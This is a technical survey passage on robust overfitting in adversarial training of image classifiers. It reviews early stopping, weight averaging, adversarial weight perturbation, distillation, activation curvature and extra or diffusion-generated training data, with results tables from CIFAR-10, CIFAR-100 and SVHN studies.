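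Rice and colleagues used 1,000 validation images for CIFAR-10. Attacking them adds only about 2% to the computation in each epoch, because the 49,000 training images go through the same kind of attack. Ending a run at epoch 110 instead of 200 would save almost half the training time. The validation attack should take several steps even if training uses FGSM, since an FGSM check would miss catastrophic overfitting.

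The larger drawback of early stopping is often lower clean accuracy, which can keep improving after robust accuracy has peaked. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images held out for validation. Early stopping raised its robust accuracy from 49.25% to 51.06% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.73% to 81.62%. On CIFAR-100, early stopping raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. When Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget, its clean error was lower at the best checkpoint (37.5%) than at the end (39.9%), so early stopping improved clean accuracy.

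Stopping training early also means that the network learns less from its training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 resisted attacks on about 60% of its training images at around epoch 100, compared with about 80% at epoch 200. A better method would let the network keep learning from these images without memorising them.

Label noise can make robust overfitting worse, but early stopping helps linear models even when the data contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) analyses linear classifiers trained on a robust version of the logistic loss. Training indefinitely leads to the classifier with the largest robust margin on the training data. Stopping earlier, or adding an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, gives a different classifier with lower clean and robust risk.

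### Penalties, image augmentation and extra images

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

- **ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties** add the sum of the absolute weights, or of their squares, to the training loss.
- **Cutout** blanks out a random square in each image. The best square was 14 pixels wide, in images 32 pixels wide.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.
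- **Semi-supervised learning** adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labels first.

Each remedy was tuned separately. The table gives robust and clean error, first at the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and then at the end of training. For early stopping, the final figures are instead for the checkpoint chosen using the validation images.

| Remedy | Robust error, best → final | Clean error, best → final |
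|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% → 46.9% | 18.2% → 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% → 53.0% | 15.4% → 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% → 55.2% or 51.4% | 14.9% → 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% → 48.8% | 16.4% → 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% → 49.1% | 19.0% → 23.3% |
| Semi-supervised learning | 40.2% → 47.1% | 17.2% → 23.0% |

Rice and colleagues give two values for the final error with the ℓ2 penalty, 55.2% and 51.4%. The 8.8-point rise they report implies 55.2%, but ℓ2 would be the best explicit penalty, as they say it is, only if the error were 51.4%. Both values are well above the 46.9% error from early stopping.

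No remedy had a lower final error than early stopping. Weak penalties didn't prevent overfitting, and strong ones prevented it only by restricting the network so much that it performed as poorly on the training data as on the test data. With mixup, test error kept falling through most of training, but clean accuracy was greatly reduced.

The best robust errors in the table are the results of combining each remedy with early stopping. Adding cutout made no difference, and adding the ℓ1 penalty increased the error. The ℓ2 penalty and mixup reduced it by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Only semi-supervised learning gave a clear improvement, of 6.5 points. It doubled the work in each epoch and still needed early stopping, because its robust error fluctuated by almost 10 points.

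### Averaging the weights

Late in training, each update moves the weights around without necessarily improving them. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights w̄ are an average of the weights w seen so far. There are two common rules:

- Exponential moving average: w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w, with τ slightly below 1.
- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA): w̄ ← (nw̄ + w)/(n + 1), where n is the number of checkpoints already in the average.

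Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and training passes through w = 0.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The average loss of these four networks is 0.025, but their average weight is 1, where the loss is zero. Either averaging rule needs memory for another copy of the weights but almost no additional computation, because the attacks still target only the main network.

Weight averaging removes fluctuations more easily than a steady drift. With τ = 0.999, the moving average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or under three epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. If the network has been overfitting for 50 epochs, nearly all of that average comes from overfitted weights. Averaging many epochs equally would retain more of the earlier weights.

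*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead uses the averaged weights as a fallback in one-step training. A check resets the network to these weights if it collapses. This only works if the averaged weights are still robust, so additional loss terms keep them in a robust region.

### Learned smoothing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the class probabilities of a teacher network. They used two teachers that they had already trained, one adversarially and one in the ordinary way. AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the objective as a weighted sum of three losses:

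a × (adversarial loss) + b × (mismatch with the robust teacher) + c × (mismatch with the ordinary teacher).

Like other soft labels, the teachers' probabilities discourage certainty about ambiguous images.

Chen and colleagues report that combining distillation with weight averaging raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets and three training methods. The robust gains are much smaller than the usual decline in robust accuracy late in training, which suggests that the baselines were early-stopped networks. If so, the method raises the best robust accuracy slightly, and its main benefit is avoiding the loss of clean accuracy that early stopping causes. The method also requires a robust teacher, which takes about as long to train as the final network.

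*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) replaces the separately trained teachers with an exponential moving average of the network's own weights. If an attack makes a cat look more like a dog, the new label gives "dog" some probability but keeps "cat" as the most likely class. The method resembles temporal ensembling but averages weights instead of predictions.

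### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. Let ρ(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w on its attacked training images. Ordinary adversarial training minimises ρ(w), while AWP solves

minimise over w: max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l.

ρ already contains one maximum, over changes to each image. The second maximum is over a single change v to the weights, which affects every image in the batch. AWP therefore favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. If one solution has a loss of 0.4 that rises to 1.0 nearby, and another has a loss of 0.5 that rises only to 0.6, ordinary training prefers the first and AWP the second.

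The limit is relative to each layer's norm because the scale of a layer's weights can be arbitrary. For example, a network that multiplies a positive input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.05 from each weight lowers the output for an input of 1 to 0.90 in the first case and to 0.50 in the second, so a fixed limit would treat identical functions differently. Subtracting 5% of each weight instead gives an output of 0.90 in both cases.

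One round of training has four steps:

1. Attack the batch of images with ten-step PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights, and shift each layer by up to γ times its norm in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and use this second gradient to update the original weights.

The update is w ← w − η∇ρ(w + v), where η is the learning rate. The method adds about 8% to training time, roughly as expected from adding one pass to the existing eleven. Taking five or ten steps to find v gave almost the same robustness as taking one. Values of γ between 0.1% and 0.5% worked well for both PGD training and TRADES.

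Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reran AWP and compared it with their own version in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. Like the weight-perturbation form of the same group's MLCAT, this version computes the weight shift only from attacked images with a small loss. It stops shifting the weights once every loss exceeds a set minimum, so it changes them little or not at all early in training. The table gives a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best and final checkpoints.

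| Dataset and norm | PGD training | AWP | Loss-limited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.32% → 45.08% | 55.54% → 54.64% | 58.55% → 58.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.79% → 20.95% | 30.89% → 30.48% | 31.17% → 30.64% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.22% → 45.13% | 59.49% → 55.16% | 61.15% → 57.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.40% → 66.02% | 72.72% → 72.48% | 74.47% → 73.84% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 40.95% → 36.24% | 45.63% → 44.98% | 45.71% → 45.05% |
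| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.71% → 65.25% | 72.80% → 68.40% | 73.35% → 69.48% |

AWP raised the best robust accuracy by three to six points in every row, so it does more than prevent the later decline. Yu and colleagues say that its gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. That fits the final ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10, where about two thirds of the 9.6-point gain comes from the smaller decline and the rest from the higher peak. The explanation does not hold for SVHN with the ℓ2 budget, where AWP made both checkpoints more robust but the decline grew from 1.5 points to 4.4.

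Part of AWP's gain remains under AutoAttack. On a Wide ResNet, AWP raised the best robust accuracy of PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04% and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. When training used 500,000 additional images, AWP added only half a percentage point, reaching 60.05%.

The loss-limited version beats AWP by a smaller margin under some attacks than others. On a Wide ResNet with PGD training, the margin was 4.3 points under 20-step PGD (62.87% against 58.57%) but only 0.8 points under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss (56.62% against 55.78%). Much of the advantage may therefore be specific to the cross-entropy loss that PGD uses.

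### Flatness and robustness

AWP is based on the idea that networks generalise better when the loss is flat around their weights, i.e. when it changes little as the weights change. To measure flatness, one can shift the weights in a random direction, attack the images again and record the new loss. Repeating the attack is essential because images that fool the original network may not fool the shifted one, so reusing them would make the loss look too flat.

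*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a clear relationship across many models between robust generalisation and the flatness of the loss around the weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed flat until the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. TRADES and early stopping both gave a flatter loss and a smaller gap than full-length PGD training.

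But flatness isn't enough to make a network robust, as several results in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* show:

- Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy.
- Raising AWP's limit to 2% made the loss flatter and the gap smaller, but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.
- Random shifts as large as the weights themselves made the loss about as flat as AWP did with a limit of 0.5%. They also made the network hard to train, and its test robustness fell.

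Test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap between them, and flatness is mainly related to the gap. A network that resists attacks on 84% of its training images and 43% of its test images has a gap of 41 points. A network that resists attacks on 40% of each set has no gap but is less robust on test images.

Yu and colleagues also varied which images AWP used to choose the weight shift. Using only images with a small loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using only images with a large loss did not prevent it and lowered robust accuracy. The effect therefore depends on which images the network's loss becomes less sensitive to weight changes on, and a general measure of flatness does not capture this.

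Memorisation may explain the correlation better. As a network memorises individual training images, its loss could become sharper and its robustness on new images could fall, without either causing the other. AWP would then work because it makes memorising harder. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to change the flatness while keeping the fit to the training images the same.

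Flatness also depends on the attack used to compute the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* finds that the one-step training loss is nearly flat along the direction from a robust network to a collapsed one. A network can therefore lose its robustness to PGD with little change in its FGSM loss, so a flat FGSM loss doesn't show that the network will stay robust.

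### Activation functions with low curvature

Another way to limit overfitting is to change the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which has a corner at zero. SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth alternative. Singla and colleagues define an activation's curvature as its largest second derivative, and argue that high curvature brings adversarial examples closer to the original inputs.

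Suppose a network's output is −1 for a correctly classified input, and the classification becomes wrong when the output reaches 0. If the output rises with a slope of 1 and no curvature, an attacker must move the input by 1. If the slope starts at 1 but the second derivative is 2, the output after a move of δ is −1 + δ + δ², which reaches 0 at δ of about 0.62. Singla and colleagues give a similar argument for a two-layer network as intuition, not as proof that lower curvature always helps.

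Their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 show a large effect on the training images and a small one on the test images. The robust accuracies are for 20-step PGD with five restarts. GELU and LiSHT are two other smooth activations.

| Activation | Curvature | Final robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test, best → final | Clean accuracy, test, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.27% | 50.31% → 47.21% | 82.44% → 82.53% |
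| ReLU | corner | 82.46% | 51.06% → 49.25% | 81.62% → 83.73% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 50.15% → 49.31% | 79.25% → 82.81% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 49.41% → 48.91% | 80.57% → 80.55% |

SiLU reduced the decline from 1.8 points to 0.5 by lowering the peak, and its robust accuracy was below ReLU's at both the best and final checkpoints. It was more useful on CIFAR-100, where it ended at 24.29% robust accuracy and ReLU ended at 18.81%. Their best checkpoints were almost equal, at 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU, so SiLU prevented most of the decline without raising the best result. It needs no additional training steps.

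ReLU's decline of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 is also unusually small. Yu and colleagues measured a decline of 7.2 points on a similar network, which would have left much more room for a different activation to improve on ReLU.

Singla and colleagues then varied the curvature directly using the function x/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose curvature is β/2. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the gap between training and test robustness grew from 1.8 to 38.6 points, yet final test robustness improved from 45.24% to 50.63%. Like flatness, the size of this gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how good a network is.

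Low curvature may also matter less in large networks. In Wide ResNets, SiLU with a width factor of 4 did as well as ReLU with a width factor of 15, but at large widths the two activations ended with about the same robust error.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

Adversarial distillation trains a small network, the student, to match a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. Lee and Chung found that teachers with higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust students. When a network's own earlier checkpoints were used as teachers, distilling from the best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, while distilling from the final one made it worse.

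Their explanation concerns training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They called an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks, each taken at its peak robust accuracy, misclassified it under attack. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones couldn't, so bad labels can't fully explain why images are unlearnable.

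A large teacher may be confident about an image because of a feature that the student can't represent. The student can then match the teacher's confidence only by memorising noise in that particular image. In a two-class model, the slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output is

(student's probability for the correct class) − (teacher's probability).

If the student outputs 0.5 because it has found no useful feature, a teacher output of 0.99 gives a slope of −0.49, which keeps pushing the student's output up. A teacher output of 0.5 gives a slope of zero, so training doesn't push the student to memorise anything.

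Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer student whose weights cannot respond to one of the two robust features in the data. With an uncertain teacher, the student's robust error on learnable images approaches zero over long training. With a confident teacher, or with ordinary adversarial training, the student memorises noise in at least one unlearnable image and its robust error is at least about one half. This failure is far more extreme than the late decline in real networks. The model explains how memorising a few images can harm others, but it can't predict the size of the effect.

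They also tested the idea on real photographs by replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher overfitted more, while distillation from an uncertain teacher stayed stable. This agrees with the earlier finding that removing the hardest images prevents robust overfitting.

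The next table compares five distillation methods with two teachers. On unlearnable images, the average entropy of the predictions was 0.059 for the confident teacher and 1.882 for the uncertain one. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 to 2.30. Each cell gives the student's final accuracy under AutoAttack, then the drop in robust accuracy from its peak.

| Distillation method | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
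|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07%, 8.04 points | 49.62%, 0.40 points |
| IAD | 40.49%, 7.62 points | 48.66%, 0.71 points |
| RSLAD | 38.40%, 7.42 points | 49.86%, 0.31 points |
| AdaAD | 40.51%, 8.03 points | 52.08%, 0.50 points |
| IGDM | 43.91%, 5.06 points | 52.73%, 0.71 points |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Even the worst method with the uncertain teacher beat the best method with the confident teacher by almost five points. Average clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the uncertain teacher (85.10% against 84.33%).

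Comparing two teachers can't isolate the effect of entropy, because they also differ in architecture and training data. A larger set of public models gives better evidence: a teacher's entropy on unlearnable images correlated strongly with its student's robust accuracy. Lee and Chung suggest choosing teachers by this entropy. To avoid training 60 networks, they measure it on the images that a single PGD-trained network misclassifies under attack at its peak.

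The uncertain teacher came from low-temperature distillation, a method that trains on softened labels. *LTD* (2021) argues that a teacher should provide better labels and need not be robust itself. Combined with AWP, the method reached 58.19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Changing the student's training can also make a confident teacher less harmful. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives more weight to attacked images on which the teacher's guidance carries over to the student. It reports higher AutoAttack accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and earlier distillation methods in every setting tested. It also reports a large reduction in robust overfitting with a teacher that had produced poor students.

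## More training data and synthetic data

With enough extra training images, the late decline in robustness disappears and the best robust accuracy can rise by about ten percentage points. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs and later millions of images from generative models.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a simple problem that is easy to learn from one example unless there is an attacker. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

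The learner averages y·x over n training examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results:

- One example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, if ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼.
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than 50% robust error on average, however much computing power it has. This result assumes that σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and that θ is itself random.

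Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. After one training example, the margin on a new clean input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. Its weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4.1. This noise mostly cancels out on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit every weight. The attack lowers the margin by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, or about 10,200, and succeeds about half the time. Averaging four examples reduces the average absolute weight to about 2.2, so the attack lowers the margin by only about 5,400 and nearly always fails.

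Whether robust learning needs more examples depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, so rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1. With this rounding, one example is enough for robust learning, as it is for standard learning. Adding a similar thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

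Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Their theory helps explain why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but it doesn't model training over epochs, so it can't explain why robustness falls late in training.

### Unlabelled photographs

Most of the extra examples don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under attack, which doesn't require knowing the correct label.

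Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions to label the unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 photographs to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. That classifier was 96.0% accurate on clean test images, so most of the new labels were probably right. A WRN-28-10 (a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10) trained with TRADES on the larger dataset reached 62.5% accuracy under a tuned PGD attack. The same architecture reached 54.1% without the extra photographs, and it needed early stopping because its robust accuracy fell towards the end of training. The network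 trained with the extra photographs showed no such decline.

Rice and colleagues still needed early stopping when they trained with the same number of extra images. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, because Carmon and colleagues lowered it smoothly along a cosine curve.

On SVHN, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images with predicted labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the extra images, not from correct labels.

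The extra images need to be relevant. In the Gaussian model, if only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples contain any signal, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When α is one half, that means twice as many relevant examples and four times as many in total. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues still found a noticeable gain when half the added images were random.

### Augmentation combined with weight averaging

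Augmentation creates new training images by altering existing ones. Augmentation alone had not beaten early stopping, but *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that it works much better with weight averaging. Their most effective method was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another.

The usual augmentation pads each image and crops it at a random position. Without weight averaging, replacing this with CutMix prevented the late decline in robust accuracy but did not raise the peak. A WRN-28-10 reached about 52.5% robust accuracy with CutMix and 53.7% with ordinary cropping. Weight averaging added about five points for CutMix, bringing it to 57.50%, but less than one point for cropping, which reached 54.44%.

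Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks that combine their predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Three checkpoints from one CutMix run had similar robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With ordinary cropping, the later checkpoints are worse, so including too many of them lowers the averaged network's accuracy. Averaging over a longer stretch of training therefore kept helping with CutMix but helped only up to a point with cropping.

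### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image over many small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one to generate up to 50 million images for CIFAR-10. They trained it only on the original 50,000 photographs, so the method needed no outside data.

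In their main test of data volume, they trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs. They defined an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of how many were available, so every run took the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column, calculated from their settings, is the average number of times each generated image appeared in training.

| Generated images | Best → final | Drop in points | Appearances of each generated image |
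|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% → 45.29% | 9.08 | – |
| 50,000 | 55.71% → 48.85% | 6.86 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% → 53.42% | 5.43 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% → 59.11% | 0.80 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% → 62.77% | none | 28 |
| 1 million | 63.35% → 63.50% | none | 14 |
| 50 million | 64.53% → 64.51% | 0.02 | under 1 |

The decline almost disappeared with 200,000 generated images, but the best accuracy kept rising with more images. Going from 1 million to 50 million added only about one point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to use them all. Five repeats of the 1-million run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the main differences in the table are not noise.

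Augmentation no longer helped once generated images were available. With 1 million of them, CutMix gave 62.81% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for ordinary cropping.

### Scaling studies and the leading results

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on network size and data volume. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using almost every image only once. They then fitted the test loss with

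L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The values of B and E depend on the quality of the images. With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation calls for a network about ten times as large and ten times as many images. With poor images, it's better to put more of the computation into a larger network.

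The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 results from these four groups changed at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first robust accuracy was measured with PGD, and the others with AutoAttack or a slightly extended version of it.

| Source | Extra images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | None (CutMix) | WRN-70-16 | 87.25% | 60.07% |
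| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 500 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress has since slowed, and the top model in Bunzel's 2026 review has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that it would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

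Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people labelled all the other images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted limit is suggestive, but the estimate comes from three people, and the limit was extrapolated far beyond the measured runs. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them.

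In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a less favourable comparison with human vision. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a network was at least 90% confident they belonged to a chosen class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 20 at most. Across 18 networks, the range of images was narrower for the more robust ones, but even for the most robust it was far wider than people would accept. The 90% estimate concerns only small changes to real photographs, so these results don't contradict it.

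*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models for more than generating images. It trains a classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets and training settings.

### Repeats, coverage and computation

Adding images can help because each image is repeated less often, because the training set covers more of the kinds of images used in testing, or because the network trains for longer. These effects are hard to separate. If computation is fixed, doubling the number of different images halves how often each one is repeated on average.

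Repeating the original photographs many times need not cause overfitting if there are enough other images. Carmon and colleagues drew half of every batch from the original 50,000 images, so each one appeared about 100 times. Wang and colleagues trained a network for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images, drawing a fifth of each batch from the originals. Each original appeared about 480 times, yet robust accuracy was 67.31% at the best checkpoint and 67.30% at the end. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after fewer than 100 epochs.

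These results don't rule out an effect from repeating the whole training set. CutMix gives some evidence of such an effect, since it prevented the decline and makes exact repeats rarer without adding new photographs. But it also makes the images harder to fit, which could explain why it prevented the decline.

The best control for coverage is to change the quality of the generated images while keeping their number and the training time fixed. Wang and colleagues did this by varying the number of steps the diffusion model took. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. Training with one million images at an FID of 35.54 gave 57.78% robust accuracy, and training with one million at an FID of 1.82 gave 63.35%. Images that better match the real data therefore improve robustness even when the number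 of times each image is repeated and the training computation stay the same. The experiment did not compare best and final checkpoints, so it does not show whether better images reduce the late decline in robustness.

More computation helps only if there is enough data. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13% and left the final accuracy below 45%.

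Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters to 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier record network, which had 267 million parameters. Training used the same amount of computation for both, but the smaller network was trained on more images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of network size. Their main scaling runs also can't separate the effect of coverage from that of training time, because a network trained on each image only once must train for longer to use more images.

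### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, prove that more data can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. Their main result concerns two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier with a limit on the size of each weight, and the loss −y(w·x), which rewards a large margin without limit. When every coordinate has the same average signal μ and the same noise, the effect of more data depends on the budget ε:

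- If ε is small compared with μ, more data always lowers the clean test loss.
- If ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. The rising stage gets longer as ε approaches μ.
- If ε is at least μ, the loss eventually rises and keeps rising.

Suppose the input has one coordinate and the weight must lie between −1 and 1. Let m be the average of y·x over the training examples. Adversarial training sets the weight to 1 if m is above ε, to −1 if m is below −ε, and to 0 otherwise. Now suppose μ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and ε = 1.2. As the training set grows, m settles near 1, which is between −ε and ε, so training more often sets the weight to 0 and the classifier ignores the input.

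| Training examples | Average clean test loss | Average robust test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 400 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

In this example, more data make the clean loss worse by helping the model lower its robust loss. An attacker with this budget can more than cancel the average signal, so the best robust strategy is to ignore the input.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely have a budget as large as the signal. They also prove a similar result for classification error in a two-dimensional problem with large perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images, both clean and robust accuracy rose with the amount of data, as expected with a relatively small budget.

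### New images under the same attack

More images give a better estimate of the average loss under the training attack, but they don't bring that attack closer to the true worst case. If FGSM steps over the same bend in the loss on every image, adding images would not reveal the problem. The studies of extra data described above used multi-step attacks, so they don't show whether more images would prevent catastrophic overfitting.

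Multi-step training carries over better to other attacks, but extra data did little to close the remaining gap. In the data-volume experiment of Wang and colleagues, models trained without generated images had a final accuracy 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD, and training with 50 million generated images reduced that difference to 0.7 points. New images also do not widen the threat model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that even leading models are vulnerable to simple translations and rotations.

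The same applies to a detector that has learned the traces of one attack. Training it on more examples of that attack should improve its recall on new ones, but its recall on a held-out attack may stay the same or fall. Training on a wider range of attacks addresses this more directly than collecting more examples of one.
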